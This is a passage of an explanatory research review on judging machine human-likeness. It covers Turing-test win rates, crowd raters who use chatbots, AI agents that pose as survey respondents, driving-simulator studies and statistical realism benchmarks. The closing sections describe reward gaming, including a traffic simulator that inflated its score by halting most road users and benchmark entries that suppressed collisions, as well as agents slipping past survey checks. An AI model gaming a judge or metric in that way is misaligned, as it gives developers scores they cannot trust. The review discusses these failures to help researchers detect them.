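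Raters who guess pull every win rate towards 50 per cent. If a fifth of the answers are guesses, a true rate of 60 per cent becomes 58, and the number of judgements needed rises from 196 to about 306. A larger sample can make up for this when researchers are looking for a difference, but it makes a false conclusion more likely when they want to show that there is none. If half of the answers are guesses, a machine that attentive raters pick 42 per cent of the time will score 46 per cent, and researchers with a large enough sample will wrongly conclude that it is within 5 points of chance.

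Crowd workers may be careless even when researchers take precautions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers classify texts from published studies, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. The workers agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did, on both the more and the less reliable tasks.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

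If a crowd worker asks a chatbot which of two texts is human-written, the answer is no longer a human judgement, though it may be better than the worker's own. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 per cent of 155 researchers said they had seen signs of language model use in the data they collected from crowd workers. This figure counts researchers who noticed any use at all, so it does not show how much of the data was affected.

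Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, the site that supplied Jones and Bergen's online participants. About 68 per cent of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 per cent of their 712,930 submissions. The 5 per cent of workers who used it most often for studies produced 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

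If ChatGPT affects 1 per cent of judgements, it can move a win rate by at most one point. That hardly matters in a study designed to detect a win rate of 60 per cent, but it is half the difference between 50 and 52 per cent. The true share of affected judgements may be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies.

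Researchers rarely catch AI use in submissions. They approved payment for 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions were known to forbid AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

Programs can also take part without any human worker. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' computer for the price of the electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Their written answers differed clearly from people's, while their ratings and response times were much closer. A study that records only forced choices therefore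 lacks the best evidence of whether a person or a program made them. Researchers can recover some of that evidence by asking for a short written reason.

Such agents still seem uncommon. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up no more than 1 per cent of respondents on most recruitment sites. But their low cost gives people a reason to use them, and larger studies with simple questions are the easiest to automate.

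### Raters who learn and models that disappear

Researchers can save money by asking each rater for more judgements, but a rater's accuracy may change along the way. Accuracy varied with the number of games completed among Jones and Bergen's online participants, but not among the undergraduates. If raters improve from 55 to 65 per cent accuracy during a session, the average of 60 doesn't accurately describe either new or practised raters. Researchers should at least vary the order of the systems, so that no system is always judged when raters are most accurate, and report early and late judgements separately.

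A developer may also change or withdraw the model being judged. OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025 that it would shut down GPT-4.5 on 14 July, according to a post on its developer forum. Jones and Bergen published the final version of their study ten months later, and by then nobody outside OpenAI could collect more judgements to check GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent.

OpenAI also plans to shut down other models used in these experiments, including the standard version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models such as GPT-4.5 may get only about two weeks. A study that needs thousands of judgements can easily take longer than that to plan, fund and run.

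Researchers can make a comparison easier to repeat by including a model with public weights, such as LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone with enough computing power can run again. They can also publish their transcripts, as Jones and Bergen did. New raters can then judge the old conversations, although they cannot ask the model their own questions.

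## Judging behaviour in dangerous situations

With enough money, researchers can collect thousands of judgements of a chatbot, but they cannot put raters on a real road with a car that swerves at the last moment, because the raters could get hurt. For near-collisions and other emergencies, raters have to watch recordings or use a simulator, and they may judge the car differently than if they had been there. If they do, and if human-likeness matters most in emergencies, then researchers know least about it in the situations where it is most important.

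### Where human-likeness matters

Human-likeness matters in an emergency when a machine stands in for a person. Engineers test self-driving cars among simulated pedestrians, and if these do not give way to an approaching car, the tests will contain collisions that real people would have avoided. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, found this fault in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its pedestrians gave way in fewer than 20 per cent of encounters, however fast or close the car was. In recordings from real junctions, slow-moving pedestrians three to five metres from a car gave way more than 80 per cent of the time.

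The case is weaker for the self-driving car itself. Other people need to predict what it will do, but mostly in everyday traffic, where they have time to act on the prediction. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, blame overcautious or unclear driving for many failures at junctions. Their examples include a group of Cruise self-driving cars that stalled at a San Francisco intersection in 2022. In the last second before a collision, people have little time to predict what the car will do, and its passengers want it to avoid the crash even if no human driver could.

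### What researchers can put raters through

Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, call testing human-likeness in real traffic "almost impossible". Researchers would need a large area of controlled road, and a car that repeatedly cut in front of the rater might eventually hit them.

Passengers can judge ordinary driving on real roads, but researchers cannot safely test dangerous manoeuvres this way. In one experiment on real roads, 69 passengers rode with a human or an AI driver and judged which it was. They recognised the AI driver more often than chance, so it failed the test. But a passenger cannot test how the car responds to another driver, and no responsible researcher would stage a near-collision with passengers on board.

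*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviews studies of how drivers deal with self-driving cars. Most took place in simulators, presumably because real encounters are risky and hard to control. In many of these, the "self-driving" car followed a fixed script and did not react to the participant. Other researchers have studied public videos of encounters with real self-driving cars, but each video shows a single incident that nobody can repeat.

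Simulators let people experience an emergency. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to stay close behind a car that braked without warning, while another car followed closely behind them. The participants did not rate anyone, but raters could go through the same experience.

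However, the car in front braked again only four to seven seconds after each event, so participants always knew they would soon have to stop. Real emergencies are rare and surprising. If researchers staged one every ten minutes to preserve the surprise, a rater would judge only six an hour.

Simulated danger can also upset people or make them ill. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) warned volunteers about possible virtual accidents or deaths before putting them into virtual cars. One group then experienced a simulated crash.

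### Watching a lane change and driving through it

Woo and Ahn compared watching with taking part. They linked two driving simulators so that one car could cut in front of another. A person always drove the car behind. The car that cut in had either a human driver or one of three driver models:

- The pre-optimised model used a plan that a computer had worked out in advance, balancing safety, comfort and progress. The plan drew on data about how real drivers respond when someone cuts in.
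- The game-theory model treated the lane change as a game between two drivers and weighed safety against the space it could gain.
- The rule-based model kept a constant speed and moved over only if the gap was large enough, like the lane-change assistants in many ordinary cars.

In the first part of the study, 92 people watched 16 video clips, which showed each driver cutting in from four starting positions. The clips combined the view from the car behind with a view from above. In the second part, raters themselves drove the car behind. Both groups made a yes/no judgement about whether the driver cutting in was human.

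| Driver of the car that cut in | Called human by people watching | Called human by people driving |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 69% | 75% |
| Pre-optimised model | 74% | 62.5% |
| Game-theory model | 63% | 62.5% |
| Rule-based model | 35% | 12.5% |

Raters who watched called the pre-optimised model human slightly more often than the real person, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Raters who drove called the real person human more often than any of the models. Compared with the human reference rate, all three models did worse with raters who drove than with those who watched. In the bell-curve model, the person's lead (Δ) over the rule-based model was about 0.9 among raters who watched and 1.8 among those who drove, and the lead over the pre-optimised model was −0.15 and 0.36 respectively.

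These changes may mean very little. Every percentage from the driving part is a multiple of 12.5, which suggests eight judgements of each driver. If so, six raters called the person human, five said the same of each of the two better models, and one said it of the rule-based model. If driving made no difference, a result this low for the rule-based model would still occur about one time in six. Woo and Ahn describe the sample as small and were still recruiting, aiming for more than 30 participants.

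The raters who drove also explained their answers. They found a lane change more human when the car's sideways speed built up and then died away. A sudden turn of the steering wheel at the start seemed unnatural, and so did slowing down while crossing the lane marking. The clips showed all of this too, but Woo and Ahn argue that such differences are subtle on video and much more obvious to someone driving. The drivers may also have paid closer attention because they, unlike the viewers, had to give reasons.

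Woo and Ahn plan to use videos to screen out poor models and then have people drive against the rest. This would save money, since the rule-based model did badly with both viewers and drivers. But neither group judged an emergency, because every lane change was routine.

### Touch, immersion and control

Someone who takes part can feel the movement, see it up close and influence what happens. Two experiments help show which of these matters.

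Mignone, Parziale and colleagues (2023) studied touch in *Observation vs. interaction in the recognition of human-like movements*. They recorded people drawing simple shapes and made two artificial versions of each drawing that followed the same path, one at a constant speed and one that changed speed with the curve, as a human hand does. Thirty-six raters first watched animations of a hand drawing the shapes and said whether each movement was human or artificial. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of movement.

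A week later, the same raters put on sleep masks and ear muffs and held the tip of a robot arm while it drew. They now recognised the constant-speed movement as artificial 78 per cent of the time. But they called the curve-based movement human 56 per cent of the time, and the published figures imply that they called the real human movement human only 53 per cent of the time. Touch therefore helped them to recognise the constant-speed movement as artificial, but not the more lifelike curve-based one.

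Practice does not seem to explain the improvement, because the raters did no better when they repeated the visual test straight afterwards. However, they felt three movements before each verdict on the robot, whereas the visual test showed them one animation at a time, so they had more evidence when judging the robot. The robot also repeated a fixed movement whatever the raters did. The researchers had made it as harmless as possible, with a barrier in front of the rater and a tip that would break before it hurt anyone's hand, so the study did not show how a human-like robot should behave when something goes wrong.

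Birchler and colleagues tested the effects of immersion and control separately. Fifty people rated the safety of simulated journeys in a self-driving car, first on a screen and then in a virtual-reality headset. The headset made no statistically significant difference to their ratings, but participants rated the journeys as significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard. This comparison is imperfect because the condition with control always came last and participants could use the keyboard to make the car drive more safely. Even so, a more lifelike view may not be enough to make people judge a journey as they would if they were taking part in it.

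### What raters discover when they can interfere

Raters who take part can also try to provoke a mistake. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive on a simulated motorway with another car controlled by either a person or a driver model. The two cars met at a slip road, behind a slow lorry, and at a point where both had to swap lanes. Participants went through each situation three times with each driver, and the researchers encouraged them to try different ways of interacting while saying what they noticed.

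On the slip road, some participants accelerated so that the other car, which the model controlled, could not merge in front of them. The model had no behaviour for this case, so the car drove along the hard shoulder or vanished at the end of the lane. Half of the participants commented on this. Someone watching a recording of a driver who let the car merge would not have seen the fault.

The researchers told participants that a computer controlled every car, so they asked them to rate how realistic the behaviour was from 1 to 7 rather than say who was driving. They counted ratings of 5 to 7 as "human" and 1 to 3 as "model", and left out the 4s. By this method, 105 of 156 ratings (67 per cent) were right. Guessing would almost never produce that many right answers, and participants also rated the model as clearly less realistic, so they could tell the difference, although they often made mistakes.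 Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants could not reliably distinguish the model from a person.

The published breakdown wrongly assigns 108 ratings to the human driver, who received only 90. If the rows and columns are swapped, the numbers make sense, and participants rated the human driver as human 86 per cent of the time and the model as human 52 per cent of the time. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0.

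Dong and colleagues found accuracy closer to chance. Their driving system uses a language model to work out what other drivers intend and choose a manoeuvre. The rater drove straight across a simulated junction without traffic lights while another car turned left across their path. A curtain hid whether a volunteer or the system was driving the other car. In 44 tests with 22 volunteers, raters correctly identified the driver as human or machine 57 per cent of the time.

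With so few tests, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71 per cent, a range that includes the accuracy expected from guessing and the 67 per cent in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Dong and colleagues call the result preliminary but also describe the system as "already quite close" to real drivers in human-likeness.

The raters judged only one kind of manoeuvre, a left turn, so their judgements provide little evidence about emergencies. Even with the fastest input format, the language model took 3.9 seconds on average to respond. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, the highest starting speed in the researchers' performance tests, covers 39 metres in that time. A system can therefore make a convincing left turn and still respond far too slowly when a child runs into the road.

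### Near-collisions seen from above

Pu and colleagues asked raters to judge dangerous events. They trained simulated cars and pedestrians on 336 real conflicts at junctions, in which a car and a pedestrian were less than five seconds from a collision, and then trained them further in the CARLA simulator. They picked four scenes and made three videos of each, all showing the scene from above. One used CARLA's standard controls, one used the new model, and one replayed the movements of real people.

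Fifty-one people with a background in transport rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the 12 videos reflected real behaviour. The researchers removed seven for inattentive or biased answers and analysed the other 44. CARLA's videos scored between 2.3 and 2.6 on average, and the new model's about 4.0. The new model averaged 0.01 points below the real movements, and the plausible range for the difference was −0.18 to 0.16. That range is well within the 0.5-point limit Pu and colleagues had set for treating the two as equivalent, which is much better evidence of similarity than a non-significant result.

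However, the claim that the model's behaviour is indistinguishable from real behaviour goes too far. Raters were never asked which videos showed real movements, and two sources can get the same average rating even if raters can tell them apart. Excluding seven raters may also have affected the comparison with CARLA. Some of them gave high scores to almost everything, which could mean that they were careless or that they saw little difference between the videos.

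The bigger limitation is that each source appeared in only four scenes, all with a car turning right. More raters would make the scores for these scenes more precise, but would not show how the model behaves in other scenes. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which presents a program for generating hazardous traffic situations, also relies on 12 videos. Thirty experienced drivers rated how realistic the surrounding vehicles' paths were.

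A view from above may also hide what makes an emergency difficult. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the pedestrian and the driver cannot see each other until the last moment, but a viewer looking down sees both all along. The viewer may then find a late reaction unrealistic, even though a human driver would react just as late. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) still describes simulating realistic dangerous encounters with a blocked view as a challenge.

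Raters also need to know what kind of realism to judge. When Birchler and colleagues asked participants to explain their realism ratings, 46 of the 141 points they raised were about the look of the scenery, cars and other objects, and only 10 were about whether the traffic obeyed the rules and behaved sensibly. Answers to a general question about realism may therefore mostly reflect how good the graphics look.

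*ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a system that generates videos of traffic, avoided this problem by asking raters about other road users' reactions and visual quality separately. Raters compared its videos with those of five other systems, 623 times for each question. Both videos in a pair began with the same scene and showed the same manoeuvre by the test car. Raters chose *ReactDrive* more often for the reactions than for visual quality, so they did not simply pick the better-looking video.

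However, they were stating a preference between two machines and had no real behaviour for comparison. If a recorded driver braked, nobody knows how the surrounding traffic would have reacted to a swerve. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists plausible reactions to such untried manoeuvres as one possible goal of simulation. Other goals are to match the statistics of real traffic, which a program can check without raters, and to reproduce the mental processes behind human driving.

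### A human-like driver can be a dangerous one

People make mistakes at the wheel, so a perfect imitation of human drivers would crash as often as they do. Tang and colleagues' driver model deliberately includes some of these mistakes, such as misjudging distances and speeds, and noticing things late when there is too much to attend to. These errors are useful in a simulated driver but would be defects in a car that carries passengers.

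It did not make the model convincing either. More than half of the participants complained that the model cut them off sharply when the two cars had to swap lanes. The researchers suspect that its default settings were too aggressive and that its late perception made it overestimate the gap.

A human-likeness score can also barely reflect a large difference in safety. Suppose that people crash in 10 per cent of emergency braking tests and a self-driving car in only 1 per cent, and that they otherwise drive alike. A rater sees one test with each and has to say which driver is the person. The best strategy is to pick the driver that crashes if only one does, and to guess otherwise. In 9.9 per cent of pairs only the person crashes, and in 0.9 per cent only the car does. The rater guesses in the other 89.2 per cent and is right half the time, so the rater is right in 9.9 + 44.6 = 54.5 per cent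 of all pairs.

The car's win rate is 45.5 per cent, although it crashes a tenth as often as people do. A driver model that crashed as often as people would have a slightly higher win rate, 50 per cent. Researchers would need about 970 independent judgements to distinguish the car's win rate from 50 per cent.

People do not necessarily want a car to drive like a person, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 24 people rode in a moving simulator that replayed the driving of one cautious and one aggressive person. In a third ride, a neural network that had learnt from human drivers controlled the car. Participants rated how comfortable each ride was and how natural, meaning how close it was to their own driving.

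Participants found the recordings of both human drivers, one cautious and one aggressive, more natural than the neural network's driving. Overall, though, they did not rate the aggressive driver as clearly more comfortable than the network. The 11 participants who most liked thrills found the aggressive driver about as natural as the cautious one, but they too were most comfortable with the cautious one. The researchers had checked the recordings for unusual manoeuvres, so participants did not rate any emergencies.

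Some proposals confuse testing for human-likeness with testing for safety. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, reported a plan for "a Turing Test for the road" that would set a minimum performance standard for self-driving cars. Despite the name, such a standard needs a test of safety, which does not require raters to guess who is driving.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test in which driving software has to avoid a collision in 14 kinds of risky situation. Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, passed 6 of the 14. It took 1.02 seconds to react when merging into a roundabout and 1.31 seconds when someone used a pedestrian crossing, which is slower than 75 per cent of human drivers. A rater might not find the delay inhuman, since a quarter of human drivers are no faster.

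How safe a car seems can differ from how safe it is, so Scarì and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how safe drivers feel near a self-driving car separately from how well the car completes a manoeuvre. In their simulator study of motorway merging, they used encounters between two human drivers as the standard for both measures.

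## Replacing human raters with classifiers and statistics

Developers may produce thousands of versions of a system during training, and they cannot ask people to judge every one. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary study in which a person could take more than 40 seconds to rank a single traffic simulation. At that speed, one pass through the 44,920 test scenes of a widely used driving dataset would take about 500 hours. A program can do the same job cheaply and without the risk of harming human raters.

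Researchers have tried three kinds of substitute for human raters. The first is a classifier trained to tell human behaviour from machine behaviour. The second is a model trained on people's ratings to predict what raters would say. The third is to compare statistics of human and machine behaviour directly, without a judge, such as how often people and machines drive at each speed.

Suppose a game character moves exactly like a person, except that it turns only in steps of five degrees, which no player notices. A classifier given its exact path will label it a machine almost every time. A good model of players' ratings will label it human as often as players do. A statistical comparison will show that its speed matches a person's, and will reveal the fault only if the researchers thought to measure turns.

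### The Navigation Turing Test

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) compared classifiers with human raters. The task, set in a video game, was to run to one of 16 places on a large map. Seven people recorded 140 runs. Two AI agents had learnt the same task by trial and error. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the goal, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both agents reached the goal reliably, so raters had to judge them by how they moved.

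Sixty Microsoft employees watched pairs of videos side by side and said which was more likely to be human. Half saw six pairs with a person and the hybrid agent, and picked the person 84 per cent of the time. The other half saw six pairs with a person and the symbolic agent, and picked the person 77 per cent of the time. Both groups also saw four pairs with one agent of each kind. The first group picked the hybrid agent as more human 78 per cent of the time, and the second group did so 62 per cent of the time.

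These results do not fit on a single scale of human-likeness. The hybrid agent seemed more human than the symbolic agent when raters compared the two directly, but it was also slightly easier to tell apart from a person than the symbolic agent was. The two groups of raters saw different videos, which may explain the mismatch. Devlin and colleagues also suggest that a rater's judgement may depend on what else they have just seen.

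The researchers then trained six classifiers on 100 of the human recordings and 198 agent runs, each labelled by its true source rather than by human judgement. They tested the classifiers on the videos the raters had seen, which came from other players and other versions of the agents. The table shows how often each classifier picked the same video as most raters. The rank correlation, from −1 to 1, is higher when the classifier was more confident about the pairs on which raters agreed more.

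| Classifier's input | Person and agent: agreement | Person and agent: rank correlation | Two agents: agreement | Two agents: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, one moment at a time | 85% | 0.36 | 48% | −0.24 |
| Position, in short sequences | 85% | 0.17 | 40% | −0.25 |
| Video, one frame at a time | 63% | −0.04 | 23% | −0.17 |
| Video, in short sequences | 77% | 0.22 | 43% | −0.06 |
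| Picture of the path from above | 58% | 0.22 | 53% | −0.09 |
| "Bar code" (each frame squeezed into a line) | 72% | −0.01 | 48% | −0.10 |

The best classifiers agreed with raters in 85 per cent of the pairs with a person and an agent. But most raters had correctly picked the person in every one of these pairs, so a classifier that only detects the true source would look like a good predictor of human opinion. The pairs with two agents avoid this problem because neither video has a human source to detect, and no classifier did clearly better than guessing on them.

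The training labels probably explain much of this failure. Both agents were labelled "agent", so training did not reward a classifier for rating one as closer to people than the other. Both could also turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. A classifier that detected these turns would separate both agents from people, but its output would not show which agent looked more natural.

Giving the classifiers the same information as the raters did not solve the problem. The two classifiers that used only the character's position were best at telling people from agents, although the raters saw no coordinates. Devlin and colleagues think the video classifiers probably overfitted, learning accidental details of the training videos.

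The evidence is limited because the test had only 12 pairs that included a person and 8 pairs of two agents. A classifier with a true agreement rate of 75% would still match raters on four or fewer of eight pairs about one time in nine. All the rank correlations in the table could be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that the classifiers can rank agents as people do, but a larger test might have detected a weak ability.

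### An agent that passed with human raters

Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built a more convincing agent for the same game. They watched the older agents and noticed sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls and movement that was sometimes too slow. They trained the new agent with a penalty for each fault and allowed it finer turns.

Milani and colleagues recruited 92 people online to compare the new agent with human players, and 50 people for each of the older agents. Every rater judged six pairs. The median rater was right 83 per cent of the time with either older agent, but 50 per cent of the time with the new one. The researchers counted an agent as passing if the plausible range for the median included 50 per cent, so only the new agent passed.

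The median is a coarse measure here because each rater judged only six pairs, so a rater's score could be 50 or 67 per cent but nothing in between. If raters had recognised the new agent 55 per cent of the time, the median would usually still have been exactly 50 per cent. The new agent was much harder to recognise than the older ones, but a small difference between it and people could easily have gone undetected.

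When explaining their choices, raters most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to be heading for a goal. Accurate and inaccurate raters mentioned smoothness about equally often. Accurate raters more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, while inaccurate raters more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly.

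The raters also did not all answer the same question. The researchers asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One rater objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from such a height, while another thought that bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were about how people play games, 2 were about how people move in real life, and 40 were ambiguous. A model trained on such ratings would learn a mixture of answers to two questions, and of opposite beliefs about smoothness.

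### Models that predict human ratings

In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether a rater would label a face "real" or "fake", rather than the face's true source. They collected labels for 4,803 artificial faces from two image generators, ProGAN and StyleGAN. They used an image-recognition network to measure how closely each face resembled a set of reference images at seven levels, from fine detail to the whole picture. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's label from these seven measurements.

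Every face was artificial, so a classifier that perfectly identified the true source would have called them all fake. Kolchinski and colleagues instead counted their model's answer as correct when it matched the rater's, even if the rater was wrong.

| | ProGAN | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| Model's accuracy | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy from always giving the commoner label | 51% | 62% |
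| Highest possible accuracy | 78% | 71% |

The last row follows from the formula used earlier for the designers. If two raters agree on 65.5 per cent of images, then on average at most 78 per cent of raters can share the majority's view of an image. A model that gives one answer per image cannot predict individual raters' answers more accurately than that. For StyleGAN, whose faces divided raters more, the limit is 71 per cent. As machines become more convincing, a model therefore has less to learn from human ratings, just when developers most need a precise measure.

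Kolchinski and colleagues conclude that their model's answers match people's as often as people agree with each other. For StyleGAN, the model exceeds that rate by more than seven points, but it is not a better judge than people. Raters called about 62 per cent of the StyleGAN faces real, so a program that always answered "real" would have matched their answers that often. The model scored four points higher than that, which could be due to chance because the test contained only about 310 images.

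Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several people about each image. Kolchinski and colleagues collected five labels for each of another 400 faces and compared the share of "real" answers with the model's scores. The rank correlation was about 0.46 for ProGAN and 0.31 for StyleGAN. Five labels still leave some noise, so if raters agreed as often on these faces as on the others, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.83 for ProGAN and 0.65 for StyleGAN.

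### How likely is real traffic in the simulator?

Engineers who simulate traffic often use statistics in place of raters. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a benchmark from the self-driving car company Waymo. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and has to produce 32 eight-second continuations of the scene, each with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

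The recorded scene could have continued in many ways, so a realistic simulator need not reproduce the recording exactly. The benchmark therefore measures how likely the recorded behaviour is according to the simulations. For a car's speed, a program divides the possible speeds into ranges and counts how often the simulated car falls into each. It then looks up the counts for the ranges that contain the real car's speeds.

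Suppose the real car spends half its time in a speed range that contains 40 per cent of the simulated speeds, and the other half in a range that contains 10 per cent. The likelihood is the geometric mean of the two shares, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the current version measures ten features in this way. Four describe movement, three describe interactions such as collisions, and three describe how road users keep to the road and obey traffic lights. The realism score is a weighted average of the ten likelihoods.

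Even an exact copy of the recording does not score 1. If a car spends half of the eight seconds in one speed range and half in another, each range has a share of 50 per cent, so the copy gets 0.5 for speed. The recording's own score is therefore a useful reference, much like the human reference rate in a yes/no design. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists these results under the current rules.

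| Source of the behaviour | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| Lu and colleagues' simulator | 0.7145 |
| SMART-R1, the best simulator listed | 0.7855 |
| The recording itself, repeated 32 times | 0.8330 |

SMART-R1's score is 89 per cent of the way from the crudest method's score to the recording's. Ahmadi and colleagues report a slightly higher score of 0.7867 for their own simulator, RLFTSim, but they scored every simulator as if it never ran a red light, because older results lacked that measure. The same assumption raises another simulator, TrajTok, from 0.7852 to 0.7861, so the assumption could account for RLFTSim's whole lead. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but researchers can still submit simulators to the leaderboard.

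The recording has an advantage over any simulator because it contains what actually happened next. Even a perfect simulator could not predict whether a particular driver was about to turn left or right, so it would have to simulate both. It would therefore score below 0.8330, but nobody knows how far below. The leading simulators may be closer to perfect than they appear in the table. Ahmadi and colleagues also raise the possibility that scores have levelled off partly because of faults in the measure.

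A perfect imitation might not even get the highest score. Suppose that each scene has one car, and that one scene in twenty contains a collision that nobody could have predicted. A perfect simulator would produce a collision in 5 per cent of its simulations. The likelihood of the recorded outcome would then be 0.95 in the scenes without a collision and 0.05 in the others, which averages

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

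A simulator in which cars never collide would score 1 in the first kind of scene and 0 in the second, averaging 0.95. It would beat the perfect imitation on this feature because the benchmark averages likelihoods, not their logarithms, across scenes. Montali and colleagues noticed that several early entries searched for futures without collisions. They warn that this removes rare but real events, such as the mistakes of distracted drivers.

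### What the realism score misses

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the Waymo score by deliberately altering recorded traffic. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies of a recording lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Putting a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed the score, because the benchmark records only whether a collision happened in each copy, not how many there were or how long they lasted.

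The score also leaves out timing. Two cars get the same mark for speed if they spend equal time in each speed range, even if one slows down before a junction and the other only after it. That difference matters a lot to a human driver waiting to pull out.

Errors in the recordings also make the scores less reliable. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths and vehicles off the road in 16.3 per cent. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so almost all of these collisions are probably labelling errors. Cornelisse then scored a copy of the recordings that was identical except that every collision and departure from the road had been removed. It scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

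A driving model can also get a high realism score and still drive badly. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that imitates recorded drivers with agents that learnt mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but it caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of tests among recorded traffic, compared with less than 1 per cent for the best of the other agents. When each system controlled all the traffic, the imitation model reached its destination safely about 65 per cent of the time, and the other agents about 97 per cent.

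### A detectable difference may not matter to people

All these results bear on the main objection to machine judges. A classifier or statistical test can show that two kinds of behaviour differ, but the developer may want to know whether people would notice or mind the difference.

The objection applies strongly to current language models. When Hager and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Turing test transcripts, it identified the human far more often than the original raters had. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to a rater's, the two would pick the same partner in only about 53 per cent of pairs, barely above chance. The model is a poor substitute for the raters because it is so much better at identifying the human. A researcher could instead ask it which partner most people would take for human, but would then have to check its predictions against real raters.

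The objection matters more for games than for simulated traffic, where even differences that people don't notice can affect a test. Milani and colleagues' successful agent chose from only 14 movements, so a program given its exact path might recognise it, but that would not spoil the game for anyone.

A classifier can also be more useful when it finds no difference than when it finds one, because people may not notice a difference that it detects. If a strong classifier finds none in new examples, people probably will not either. This holds only if the classifier is at least as good as people at spotting differences in that material, and the experiments on picture captions showed that it may not be. Researchers can check by including faults that raters easily spot, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA.

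Accuracy doesn't show whether people mind a difference they notice, so researchers have to ask people which behaviour they prefer.

### Training against a fixed judge

A second objection applies when developers use the judge to train a system as well as to test it. Suppose a system can produce 1,000 kinds of behaviour, of which only 10 are human-like. A judge accepts 95 per cent of the human-like ones and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the rest. It classifies about 98 per cent of all behaviours correctly, but those it accepts include about 10 that are human-like and 20 that are not. Training the system only to win the judge's approval does not favour the first group over the second, and may lead it to produce the second if those behaviours are easier to produce.

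For this reason, Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward. Lu and colleagues describe a related failure in their traffic simulator, which lets engineers ask for particular styles of driving. One setting was meant to make road users move more gently, and its success was scored higher for lower speeds. An early version scored six times as high as the final one by bringing 76 per cent of the road users to a standstill. The researchers discovered this because they also measured how many road users had stopped and how their average speed compared with the recordings.

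Training on a score does not always go so wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues trained RLFTSim directly on Waymo's realism score, with a penalty for straying too far from the original simulator. The score rose from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the test scenes. In a separate comparison on other scenes, the typical distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one grew slightly, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres. These changes don't suggest serious cheating, but they also don't show that people would find the traffic more realistic.

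Developers can make a judge harder to exploit by retraining it on the system's latest behaviour. In adversarial imitation learning, the judge and the system train together, so a trick that fools the judge may later stop working. But scores from different months are not comparable when the judge has changed, so developers also need a separate judge that plays no part in training. Devlin and colleagues suggest letting the judge interact with the system, since an interactive judge may find faults that a passive one misses.

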